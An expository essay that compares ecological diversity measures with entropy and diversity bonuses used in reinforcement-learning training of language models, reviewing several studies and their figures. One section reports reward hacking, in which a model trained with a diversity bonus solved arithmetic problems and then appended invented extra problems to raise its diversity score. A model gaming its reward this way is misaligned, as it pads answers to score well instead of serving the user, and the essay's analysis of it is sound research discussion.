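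Consider three species that differ in one trait, with values 0, 0.5 and 1, such as a small, a medium and a large seed-eating bird. Their dissimilarity is the difference in the trait. If the shares are $a$, $m$ and $c$, then

$$Q = 2(0.5\,am + 0.5\,mc + ac) = m(1-m) + 2ac$$

For a given $m$, the product $ac$ is largest when the outer species have equal shares of $(1-m)/2$. Substituting gives

$$Q = \frac{1-m^2}{2}$$

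This is highest at $m = 0$, so maximizing $Q$ removes the medium bird. Keeping it at a small share lowers $Q$ only slightly, for example from 0.5 to 0.495 at 10%.

When there are many species, maximizing Rao's measure can eliminate most of them. Champely and Chessel (2002), in *Measuring biological diversity using Euclidean metrics*, had combined Rao's theory with ordinary geometric distances, which lets the measure be pictured geometrically. Champely and Pavoine give an example in *Maximal value of Rao's diversity coefficient also called quadratic entropy*, the manual page for a piece of ecological software. They treat 94 administrative departments of France as the species and compute dissimilarity from their positions on the map. The maximum of Rao's measure is then the squared radius of the smallest circle that encloses all 94. To reach it, you give positive shares to only three departments,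 all on the circle, and nothing to the other 91.

In a 2005 paper, Pavoine, Ollier and Pontier examined whether any dissimilarities suit Rao's measure, and favored ultrametric ones, the kind you get from a family tree. In terms of similarity, ultrametric means that among any three species, the similarity of any two is at least the smaller of the other two similarities. If the middle species in the example above has a similarity of 0.8 to both outer species, the outer ones must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to each other, so no species can be very similar to two species that are very different from each other. Leinster and Meckes prove that with an ultrametric $Z$ exactly one distribution maximizes diversity, and that it includes every species.

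The restriction makes sense for ancestry, which forms a tree, but not for body size, which doesn't. To fit the three birds into a tree, an ecologist has to group the medium bird with the small or the large one, losing the information that it lies halfway between them. *Rao's quadratic entropy as a measure of functional diversity* (2005), a paper on measuring diversity from several traits, reports in its abstract that the maximizing distributions in a real data set often contain zeros, but still concludes that the index is better than the alternatives. That is a reasonable position for someone who uses the index only to compare existing communities.

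### How the conversion from distance decides the outcome

Ecologists often have to convert distances between species into similarities. Leinster and Cobbold suggest $Z_{ij} = e^{-u d_{ij}}$, where the constant $u$ plays a role similar to the kernel width in the square. They also mention the linear rule used in the bird example. The table shows the proportions of the same three birds that maximize Leinster and Cobbold's diversity under several conversions.

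| Similarity of two species at distance $d$ | Share of the medium bird | Maximum diversity |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - d$ | 0% | 2.00 |
| $e^{-d}$ | 16% | 1.49 |
| $e^{-10d}$ | 33% | 2.97 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 1 | 0% | 1.24 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 0.2 | 32% | 2.84 |
| 0 for any two different species | 33% | 3.00 |

The medium bird keeps a positive share at every $u$ under the exponential rule, but under the Gaussian kernel it disappears once the width exceeds about 0.45. The birds are the same in every row, so a manager who maximizes diversity would protect or exterminate the medium bird depending on a formula she may have chosen for convenience.

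The dissimilarity between two species is 1 minus their similarity. Maximizing diversity eliminates the middle one of three species when the dissimilarity between the outer two is at least the sum of their dissimilarities to the middle one. In the earlier matrix, the dissimilarity between the outer two is 0.7 and the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Ordinary distances can't exceed this sum, because a direct route is never longer than a detour. They can equal it, as in the linear rule for the birds, where 1 = 0.5 + 0.5. With more than three species, a species can be eliminated even when the dissimilarities are ordinary distances, as the empty center of the square showed.

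### Whether removing a species is a mistake

Leinster and Meckes argue that it is reasonable for diversity to rise when a species disappears. They imagine a forest with one species of oak and ten species of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh, equally common pine species makes the forest even more dominated by pine, so diversity should fall. Removing that species should therefore raise diversity. The measure depends only on proportions, so after the removal each remaining species, including the oak, makes up a larger share of the forest.

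With a similarity of 0.8 between pines and 0 between pine and oak, adding the eleventh pine species lowers the order-2 diversity from 1.46 to 1.44 if all species have equal shares. If the manager can choose the shares, the most diverse forest with this $Z$ contains all eleven pines at 5% each and the oak at 45%. Its diversity is 2.222, slightly higher than the 2.220 of the best forest with ten pines. The forest example therefore shows that adding a species can make a community less diverse, but not that the most diverse community should leave one out. Evidence for that has to come from species like the medium bird.

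For such species the argument is weaker. The medium bird isn't a near-copy of either neighbor, and it may eat seeds that neither can crack. A conservationist might also want a near-copy as insurance, because it can do the work of a species that dies out. Leinster and Meckes reply that anyone who values the distinction between species has to put that value into $Z$ by choosing low similarities. They prove that no species disappears if each one's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. For a hundred species, this means an average similarity below about 0.01, which comes close to assuming that species have nothing in common. Less extreme similarities may also keep every species, but the manager has to compute the maximum to find out.

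The choice of $Z$ is therefore a choice about what matters. Leinster and Cobbold write that "diversity is subjective" and describe the freedom to choose $Z$ as an advantage. If one community is more diverse genetically and another is more diverse in what its species do, they find this interesting, not contradictory. They give the example of a collection of strains of *Plasmodium*, the malaria parasite. Any two strains have almost identical genomes, so comparing whole genomes gives very low diversity. A researcher who studies how the immune system recognizes the parasite should compare only the genes involved in that, and will find much more diversity. Leinster and Cobbold also point out that nobody can avoid the choice, because using Shannon entropy means choosing a similarity of 0 for every pair of different species, which is a strong assumption. They say the 0.5 in the butterfly example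 was arbitrary.

Leinster and Cobbold recommend comparing communities by plotting their diversity over a range of $q$ and $u$. By the theorem, a manager who wants to maximize diversity can ignore $q$, but must still choose one $Z$. That choice can bring back the inflation that $Z$ was meant to prevent. If the botanist who split the pines gives his ten variants a similarity of 0.1 instead of 0.9, they count as 5.3 species, and the most diverse wood is 84% pine.

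## Entropy bonuses in the training of language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a fixed vocabulary, much as an ecologist planning a forest assigns a share to each species. When trainers add a diversity bonus to the reward, they usually use the Shannon entropy of these probabilities. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and a model that chose evenly among 152,000 tokens would write gibberish.

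### Tokens, policy entropy and the bonus

A language model writes in tokens (words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks), which it chooses from a list called its vocabulary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state in training as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. The model usually receives a reward only after it finishes writing, for example 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.

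At every step the policy gives each token $a$ a probability $p_a$, and the policy entropy $H$ is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. A model that gives one token 99% and another 1% has an entropy of 0.056 nats. An entropy bonus adds up the entropies of all $T$ steps of an answer and pays for the total at a rate of $\alpha$, so training maximizes

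$$J(\pi) + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

Trainers add the bonus because training for reward alone narrows a model's outputs early. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation with a given result. On both, the probability of the model's most likely next token, averaged over many steps, soon reached about 0.99.

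Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that a policy with very low entropy nearly stops learning, because the gradient of its expected reward is never larger than twice its entropy. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to a token that leads to a wrong answer and 1% to a token that leads to the right one. The push toward the right token is its probability times its advantage, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the model gave each token 50%, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The entropy bonus is meant to keep the probabilities closer to even for longer.

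### Gibberish as the maximum

Qwen2.5-7B has 152,064 tokens in its vocabulary. Choosing uniformly among them gives the maximum entropy, ln 152,064 = 11.9 nats per step, but produces a jumble of word fragments, symbols and bits of unrelated languages. Useful policies have far lower entropy. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens have a probability above one in a million at a typical step.

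Gibberish also maximizes the whole objective, reward included, at entropy weights that trainers use. Huang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, use $\alpha = 0.001$ and let MATH answers run to 8,192 tokens. A uniform policy has an entropy of 11.9 nats per step and rarely picks the one token that ends an answer, so it usually runs to the limit and scores 0.001 × 8,192 × 11.9 = 98. A model that always answers correctly, with an entropy of 0.2 nats per step, scores at most 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. With the weight cut to 0.0001, gibberish scores about 9.8 and the correct model about 1.2.

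Shen has a theorem with the same implication. For an answer of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the bonus can cost a policy up to

$$\alpha T \ln \frac{V}{N^{1/T}}$$

in reward, on top of the ordinary training error. Here $N$ is the number of best possible answers, so $N^{1/T}$ is roughly the number of good choices per step. At the settings of one of Shen's own experiments ($\alpha = 0.002$, up to 3,072 tokens), with a single best answer, this comes to about 73. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so the theorem permits any loss at all. Yet in that experiment the bonus slightly improved the average test score.

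Training starts from a model that already writes sensible text and moves in small steps toward nearby models that score higher. It can therefore stay close to sensible text even when a very different model would score far higher. But in one run that Hu and colleagues report, with a bonus weight of 0.05, the policy's entropy climbed to its upper limit and the model ended up choosing uniformly among its options.

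### How long answers magnify a small leak

Huang and colleagues explain the harm by what they call cumulative tail risk. The bonus moves some probability from the few sensible tokens to the enormous number of invalid ones. If a share $\varepsilon$ leaks at every step, and one invalid token ruins an answer, then an answer of $T$ steps survives with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ is 97% at $T = 32$ steps, 60% at 512 and 1.7% at 4,096. In an arcade game with about ten possible actions, the agent can often recover from a random action and sometimes benefits from it, which may be why the same bonus works well there.

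Huang and colleagues never measure $\varepsilon$, and the assumption that one bad token ruins an answer is probably too strict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Reasoning with Exploration* that language models write sentences such as "Let's verify if this is correct" at steps where their entropy is high, so they catch some of their errors. The formula therefore shows that longer answers are at greater risk, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many fail.

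To test the effect of length, Huang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several limits on answer length and three bonus weights. The two mildest weights (0.001 and 0.0001) improved accuracy at the shortest limits, 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown. At longer limits, every weight lowered accuracy on MATH from 4,096 tokens upward, and even the mildest no longer helped on Countdown at 512. The strongest weight, 0.01, lowered Countdown accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512 tokens, where accuracy fell from 64.12% without a bonus to about zero.

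These experiments vary the maximum answer length, not the length of the answers the model wrote. If a model finishes most problems in a few hundred tokens, the risk per answer is the same whether the limit is 4,096 or 8,192. The pattern therefore supports the explanation but does not rule out others.

The survival formula also treats the leak as fixed, although training pushes back against it, since leaky answers fail and earn less. Let $s$ be the chance that the model answers correctly when it leaks nothing. Leaking slightly more at one step costs about $s(1-\varepsilon)^{T-1}$ in expected reward per unit of probability, and it earns about $\alpha \ln(V/\varepsilon)$ in bonus. While most answers survive, the two balance at

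$$\varepsilon \approx V e^{-s/\alpha}$$

The small Qwen model solved 2.54% of Countdown problems before training, so at a bonus weight of 0.01 the right-hand side is about 12,000. A leak can't exceed 1, so there is no balance and the bonus dominates at every level of leakage. At a weight of 0.001, the balance occurs at a leak of about one in 700,000, which is harmless over 512 tokens. This calculation is rough because trainers rescale rewards and limit the size of each update, but it agrees with what Huang and colleagues saw at both weights.

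Length matters because the reward's pressure against the leak is proportional to $(1-\varepsilon)^{T-1}$. If the leak ever reaches 0.001, that pressure is still at 97% of its original strength for 32-token answers. For 4,096-token answers it is at 1.7%, because nearly every answer already fails and avoiding one more bad token barely raises the expected reward. The entropy bonus still encourages the leak, so the leak grows.

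### The same weight on two datasets

By the same calculation, the largest safe weight is about $s/\ln V$. That is 0.042 for a model that solves half of its training problems and 0.0042 for one that solves a twentieth of them, so a weight that is safe for one set of problems can ruin training on a harder set.

In *Magistral*, a report on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) list the entropy bonus among the approaches that didn't work. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems with the bonus, its entropy fell anyway. With the same bonus weight, its entropy exploded when they trained it on mathematics and programming problems together. They don't say why the two runs differed. One possible reason is a difference in success rates, since their programming reward requires a solution to pass every test.

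Rastogi and colleagues got better results by changing a different setting. Algorithms of this family stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds a set proportion per update, often 20%. Rastogi and colleagues raised that limit to between 26% and 28%, so a rare token that appears in a successful answer can become common faster. This change does not directly reward randomness. It kept entropy up on mathematics but let it fall on the mixed problems. Adding the instruction "Be as casual and as long as you want" to the prompt also raised the model's entropy and improved its exploration.

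### How strongly the bonus pushes on unlikely tokens

Hu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the problem comes from the formula for entropy itself. Entropy changes with a token's probability $p$ at a rate of $-(1 + \ln p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. They add up this rate over the tail, meaning all tokens below some small probability, and call the sum the Total Tail Instability. With the threshold at 0.0001, the tail contains at least 142,064 tokens and the sum is at least 1.2 million. They also multiply by the length of the answer, since the bonus applies at every step. They conclude that the bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens.

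But training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. The model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and probabilities come from exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum. Raising token $a$'s logit raises its probability at a rate of $p_a(1-p_a)$ and lowers that of every other token $b$ at a rate of $p_a p_b$. Combining these rates with the one above gives the effect of a logit on entropy:

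$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -p_a(\ln p_a + H)$$

As $p_a$ goes to zero, this goes to zero too, because $p_a$ shrinks much faster than its logarithm grows.

Suppose a model gives 90% to one token and 9.99% to another, and splits the remaining 0.01% equally among the other 152,062. Hu and colleagues' sum is about 3 million for the tail and about 2 for the two leading tokens. In terms of logits, the bonus pushes the first token down with a force of 0.200 and the second up with a force of 0.197. The whole tail gets an upward push of 0.002, or 1% of the total upward force. The bonus mostly evens out the probabilities of the two plausible tokens, as trainers intend.

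The tail's share of the upward push grows quickly, however, as the tail gains probability. If the tail holds 1% of the probability instead of 0.01%, and the two leading tokens hold 90% and 9%, the tail gets 48% of the push. This fits the experiments. A mild bonus does little to a confident model whose tail is nearly empty, but a strong one can start moving probability into the tail at an accelerating rate.

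Hu and colleagues concede most of this in their remarks on the theorem. They call the sum a diagnostic of how the objective distributes pressure, and note that the factor it omits is generally small for tail tokens. They add that the actual update also depends on the optimizer and its safeguards, and say they aren't claiming the update must diverge.

Their experiment is better evidence than their theorem. They trained one model three times and tested each version on AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems. The model scored 57.92% with no bonus, 53.23% with a bonus over the full vocabulary, and 58.13% with a bonus restricted to the likelier tokens. Restricting the bonus avoided the drop in score but gained only 0.21 percentage points over using no bonus.

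Each figure comes from a single training run, and one problem is worth 3.3 points. Eight attempts at thirty problems make 240 answers, but neither 53.23% nor 58.13% corresponds to a whole number of answers, so Hu and colleagues may have scored those two models over more attempts than the first.

### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

An obvious fix is to reward entropy only among tokens that make sense. Huang and colleagues' version, Trust Region Entropy, selects a trusted set of tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and rewards the entropy of the result. The trusted set is the two most likely tokens in one variant and the smallest set that holds at least 99% of the probability in the other. In the second variant, the bonus is zero when one token has at least 99% of the probability, because the set then contains only that token.

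They also multiply the bonus by $\ln V / \ln K$, where $K$ is the size of the trusted set, to keep its maximum the same as for the full vocabulary. For two tokens the factor is about 17, which makes the effective weight between the two leading tokens 0.017. This is higher than the 0.01 that ruined Countdown accuracy when the bonus covered every token, but with the restriction accuracy rose by 2.2 points. The result is good evidence that the harm comes from which tokens gain probability and not from the strength of the bonus.

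Shen's method, AEnt, also computes entropy over a reduced set. It adjusts the bonus's weight during training, raising it when entropy falls below a chosen band and lowering it when entropy rises above the band. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three studies. The figures for Huang and colleagues' repair are for the 99% variant, and Shen's are plain averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model and test | No bonus | Bonus over all tokens | Bonus over a reduced set |
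|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Same model, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Same model, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Shen: mathematics model, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Hu and colleagues: reasoning model, 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 58.1 |

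In the first six rows, the ordinary bonus changes accuracy by less than one point, so it is nearly harmless at small weights. It may even help. In Shen's two experiments, it beat training without a bonus in eight of twelve comparisons and lost in three. It also needed less computing time to reach the best score of the run without a bonus, taking 49 GPU-hours instead of 57 in one experiment and 215 instead of 237 in the other. Shen chose each method's best point in training by its test scores, which inflates the results for all three methods.

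Whether the bonus helps may depend on how many good actions there are. Shen built an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions, of which between 1 and 15 were good. The ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were good, but not when 5 or fewer were. The reduced-set bonus still helped in those harder cases.

The size of the reduced set is hard to reconcile with the explanations based on the tail. Huang and colleagues did best when the set held two tokens or 99% of the probability. Widening it to ten tokens, or to 99.9%, lowered Countdown accuracy by about a point. In the first of two experiments, Shen drops only the least likely third of the vocabulary, which leaves about 100,000 tokens and lowers the maximum entropy from 11.9 nats to 11.5. The bonus barely moves the logits of the removed tokens, yet AEnt outscored the ordinary bonus. The adjustable weight doesn't clearly explain the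 gain either. In a separate comparison, a version with a constant weight scored about the same, though its entropy and the length of its answers rose sharply partway through. Shen leaves the theory of the reduced set to future work.

A small trusted set can also cause problems, because many steps have only one right token, such as the next digit when copying a number. The variant that always has two trusted tokens still rewards the model for spreading probability across both at these steps. On Countdown, the average probability of this model's most likely token fell to about 0.67 partway through training. With the 99% variant, it dipped early, then recovered and settled at about 0.9.

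### Using entropy without maximizing it

Cheng and colleagues do not use an entropy bonus. They found that entropy is high at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", in sentences that check earlier work, and in sentences unlike any that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. High entropy therefore marks steps where exploring is worthwhile, but raising entropy isn't a goal in itself.

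One method changes how strongly training reinforces each token the model chose. If the step had high entropy, the method adds a bonus of at most half the advantage's size to the token's advantage. The optimizer treats this bonus as a fixed number, so the bonus doesn't directly push the model toward a flatter distribution. When an uncertain choice leads to a correct answer, training makes that choice more likely, which lowers the entropy at that step and shrinks the bonus the next time.

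Cheng and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attempt by other researchers to reward a model for using words typical of reasoning. That model learned to repeat the words without reasoning any better. Cheng and colleagues report that their method lengthens answers without increasing repetition and consistently improves accuracy across several mathematics tests.

A method without an entropy bonus can also compete with the repaired bonuses. Huang and colleagues compared their method with KL-Cov, which penalizes large policy changes at the steps where a token's probability and its advantage are most closely linked. With the smaller model, KL-Cov scored 58.2% on MATH and 66.5% on Countdown, less than half a point behind the 99% variant. With the larger model, the gap on Countdown was 1.9 points.

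### Variety between answers

Trainers usually want a model to produce several different solutions to a problem, each written confidently. Per-step entropy doesn't distinguish this from a single solution written hesitantly. Hu and colleagues aim for several distinct solutions with Info-GRPO, though their method still computes entropy token by token, unlike bonuses that score the variety of whole answers.

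For each training problem, the model writes sixteen answers. Eight come from the ordinary prompt. The other eight come from the prompt with an added line that names a random seed, a number from 1 to 10. The objective includes the term

$$\lambda\left(0.5\,H_{\text{plain}} - H_{\text{seeded}}\right)$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. It pays a little for entropy in the plain answers and charges twice as much for entropy in the seeded ones. The intention is that each number comes to stand for its own confident style of solution. After training, the model gets ordinary prompts without seeds.

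If the factor were 1 instead of 0.5, and the plain answers behaved like a mixture of the seeded ones, the term would measure the mutual information between seed and answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. When Hu and colleagues tried a factor of 1, training became unstable and the AIME 2024 score fell to 52.50%, below the 57.92% of training without any bonus. With a factor of 0.5, the score was 62.08%, or ten more correct answers out of 240 than without the bonus. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the gains for four models ranged from 0.2 to 4.0 points. Adding the seeds without the entropy terms lowered one model's average from 45.04% to 42.23%.

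Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the seeds caused the gains. They didn't run a control with the same seed in every prompt, which would have separated the effect of varying the seed from the effect of penalizing entropy. Because the term penalizes entropy more than it rewards it, part of the improvement may come from making the model more confident, whereas an entropy bonus makes a model less confident.

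Hu and colleagues also report a case in which their method, Info-GRPO, produced the most varied answers but solved fewer problems than training without any bonus. They tested the weakest model they trained on AIME 2025, another set of thirty problems, and measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings of its answers. Info-GRPO had the highest diversity of six methods, 0.287, and solved 8.75% of the problems. Training without a bonus had a diversity of 0.206 and solved 10.83%. The most accurate method had a diversity of 0.217 and solved 12.08%. Their explanation is that a model that can rarely find a valid line of reasoning has few good answers to vary, so more variety mostly brings more wrong ones.

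## Rewarding a language model for varied answers

Trainers can reward variety across whole answers instead of entropy at each token. They have the language model write several answers to one prompt, measure how much the answers differ, and add that score to the reward. The usual measures compare embeddings or count shared words, and the model can raise its reward with any text that scores as different.

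### The volume that a group of answers spans

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, train models with a method they call DQO, for Diversity Quality Optimization. For each prompt the model writes $n$ answers, usually four. A small model computes an embedding of each answer, and the trainer fills a table $S$ with the cosine similarity of every two answers. The diversity score is the determinant of $S$, the squared volume introduced earlier. Training maximizes the average of

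$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i) + \alpha \ln \det S$$

minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Chen and colleagues work out which policy is best when the penalty has the same weight $\alpha$ as the bonus. It produces each group of answers with a probability proportional to

$$e^{(r_1 + \dots + r_n)/\alpha}\,\det S$$

times the group's probability under the original model. Take $\alpha = 1$ and two pairs of answers that the original model finds equally likely. In one pair both answers earn a reward of 1 and their similarity is 0.9, which gives $e^2 \times 0.19 = 1.40$. In the other pair the rewards are 1 and 0.2 and the similarity is 0.3, which gives $e^{1.2} \times 0.91 = 3.02$. The best policy therefore writes the pair with the poor answer more than twice as often.

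When two answers are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Near-duplicates get large negative scores that can outweigh any reward and destabilize training. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix $I$, a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and use $\ln\det(S + I)$. For four answers, this ranges from $\ln 5 = 1.61$ when all are identical to $\ln 16 = 2.77$ when no two have anything in common. To reduce noise in training, they also credit each answer only with the amount it adds to the score of the other three, which is 0.22 for an answer that repeats three identical ones and 0.69 for an answer unrelated to the rest.

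### One hundred city recommendations

To show the effect of the bonus, Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and give a reason. They trained it three ways and drew 100 recommendations from each version. The last column of the table converts the counts into an effective number.

| Training | Cities and number of recommendations | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
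| Reward and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Reward and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

Rewarding average distance led the model to concentrate on two cities, much as maximizing it stacked points in the corners of the square. Suppose two cities are 0.8 apart and four others are all 0.5 apart. If the model gives four answers and names each of the distant cities twice, two of the six pairs of answers have distance 0 and four have distance 0.8, so the average is 0.53. Naming each of the four closer cities once gives an average of only 0.5, so the model earns a higher reward for repeating two distant recommendations than for making four moderately different ones.

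The determinant reverses this order. With similarity equal to 1 minus distance, the two repeated cities have a determinant of 0, and the four different ones have 0.31. With the identity matrix added, the four different cities still rank higher (11.8 against 8.8), but the protection against clusters is weaker. If the four cities were only 0.2 apart, they would still score higher than the repeated pair on the plain determinant, but the pair would score higher with the identity matrix added, by 8.8 to 7.6.

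The difference in variety between eleven cities and two is smaller than it appears, because four cities account for 93 of the determinant model's recommendations, and Budapest alone for 45. The counts also come from one training run for each method, and another run might produce other cities.

This variety may not be what a traveller wants. Someone who asks for several suggestions probably wants places that differ in climate, price or things to do, and all suit the trip. The score compares embeddings of the whole answer, including the reason, so two recommendations of Budapest for different reasons count as partly different. Distance between embeddings also isn't geographic distance, since New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South. The determinant model's eleven cities include none in Africa, South America or Oceania. Tokyo's share fell from 97 to 1, but Chen and colleagues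 report no quality scores for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the new recommendations are worse, or by how much.

### Four ordinary tasks

Chen and colleagues also tested DQO on arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, news summaries, short stories that had to include given keywords, and questions and instructions from the Dolly dataset. They used small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences, scored every answer, even in arithmetic.

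On GSM8K, a model trained for reward alone solved 76.8% of the problems on the first attempt and 87.9% at least once in ten attempts. With DQO the figures were 76.3% and 91.2%, and multiplying the bonus weight by five raised them to 77.7% and 93.3%. This gain is useful when a user can check answers, as in arithmetic, because a wrong attempt does little harm and a second approach may work.

Variety alone didn't produce that gain. Chen and colleagues measure varied wording with distinct-4, the share of unique four-word sequences across ten answers. On GSM8K, a rival method that favors unlikely answers had a distinct-4 of 0.86, compared with 0.42 for DQO, but it solved only 80.4% of problems within ten attempts, fewer than training without any bonus. A bonus based on token entropy did slightly better than DQO's default setting on GSM8K but lowered the reward model's quality score on Dolly from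 5.65 to 4.71.

Chen and colleagues asked people to compare the two models' answers to 18 prompts. People rated DQO's answers as more diverse on 17 of them and rated the two models' answers as equally diverse on the other. The language model GPT-4o-mini also gave DQO's answers higher diversity scores. For the short stories, the scores were 0.8 with DQO and 0.4 without it. But according to GPT-4o-mini's assessment, many of DQO's stories had the same frame, a retired person looking back on the past, and differed mainly in the characters' names and professions. Without the bonus, most stories began with an older woman pausing. The bonus made the stories more varied, but some of the added variety was trivial.

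### A correct answer followed by another problem

Chen and colleagues used a reward model for arithmetic because the usual reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, failed when combined with the diversity bonus. The language model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing.

In one example, the prompt asked how many coins Gretchen has if 70 are gold and she has 30 more gold coins than silver. The model correctly answered 110, then added a multiple-choice problem about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve that too.

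The outcome reward depends only on the final answer to the original problem, so the extra text does not lower it. The embedding covers the whole response, so the extra text changes it. Four identical correct solutions have a diversity score of 1.61. If adding a different unrelated problem after each solution lowers the similarity between every two responses to 0.5, the score rises to 2.47, although the model still solves Gretchen's problem in only one way.

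Chen and colleagues then multiplied the bonus by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer, so that text unrelated to the prompt would earn less. With this change, the model solved a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, correctly answering 5 hours, then invented and solved another about how long Bobby walks his dog if the dog eats seven meals. The added problem was close to the prompt in topic and style but still made the answer different from the others. Because the relevance measure used the same kind of comparison as the bonus, a single piece of text could score well on both.

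The exploit disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response, because irrelevant text then lowered the reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fix has a drawback. An outcome reward is simple and hard to exploit on correctness, whereas a reward model can score an answer wrongly. A trainer might instead cut off everything after the final answer before computing the embedding, but the model could then put the filler before the answer.

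### A bonus large enough to outweigh quality

A reward model helps only as long as the diversity bonus is too small to compensate for a bad answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the weight $c$ of the identity matrix in $\ln\det(S + cI)$. A smaller $c$ penalizes similar answers more. For one of four answers, the difference between the largest and smallest possible credit is

$$\alpha \ln \frac{(1+c)(3+c)}{c\,(4+c)}$$

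At $\alpha = 1$ this is 0.47 for $c = 1$ and 2.12 for $c = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues divide rewards by the largest value they observed, so a perfect answer gets a reward of about 1. The table combines this range with their results on Dolly, where quality is the reward model's score for a single answer.

| Bonus weight $\alpha$ | Identity weight $c$ | Range of the bonus for one answer | Distinct-4 | Quality |
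|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 6.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

Answer quality holds up until the range of the bonus is about as large as the reward for a perfect answer, and it drops sharply when the range is twice that. In the last row, nearly every four-word sequence is unique, and the answers are about half as good. The reward model correctly gave these answers lower scores, but an unusual answer gained more from the bonus than it lost in reward.

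The same change had a milder effect on GSM8K. At $\alpha = 1$, reducing $c$ from 1 to 0.1 lowered first-attempt accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% but raised accuracy over ten attempts from 91.2% to 93.9%. At $\alpha = 2$, the same reduction lowered first-attempt accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%. The range isn't an exact threshold, because accuracy didn't fall at all with $\alpha = 5$ and $c = 1$, where the range is 2.35. Correct solutions to one arithmetic problem may be too similar for the model to earn the full range of the reward.

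The figures in this table can safely be compared only with each other. Chen and colleagues report a quality of 6.56 here for the setting in the third row, but 5.92 for the same setting in their main results. That difference of 0.64 is larger than the gain they report for DQO over training without a bonus, from 5.65 to 5.92, so the evidence that DQO improves quality on Dolly is weak.

### Paying only for correct answers

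A quality gate removes the diversity bonus from answers that fail a test. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, a method that uses such a gate for mathematics, where the test is whether the final answer is right. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and DIVER measures each answer's diversity in two ways. *Textual diversity* is 1 minus the average word overlap with the other seven answers. *Equational diversity* is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others.

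Hu and colleagues give a correct answer a reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.1 times its diversity score. They cap the score at 0.65, so the bonus is never more than 0.065, and they reduce the 0.1 weight as training proceeds. A wrong answer gets no bonus.

They tested the gate by removing it and giving the bonus either to all answers or only to wrong ones. In both cases, test scores fell sharply and the answers grew much longer, because long answers scored as more diverse. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Neither problem occurred with the gate in place.

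A bonus of at most 0.065 probably does so much damage because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so only relative differences count. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, seven have a diversity of 0.5 and one has 0.6. The rewards are 0.05 and 0.06, and the most diverse answer gets an advantage of 2.65. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones, with no bonus, gets the same advantage. So on problems that the model can't solve, an ungated bonus drives training as strongly as a reward for correctness would, no matter how small its weight is. The gate sets the advantages in such groups to zero.

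The same arithmetic applies when all eight answers are correct, and the gate doesn't help in that case. The most diverse answer again gets 2.65. This may be harmless, since every answer is right, but it means that diversity alone steers training on easy problems. It also fits Hu and colleagues' finding that test scores barely changed when they varied the bonus weight.

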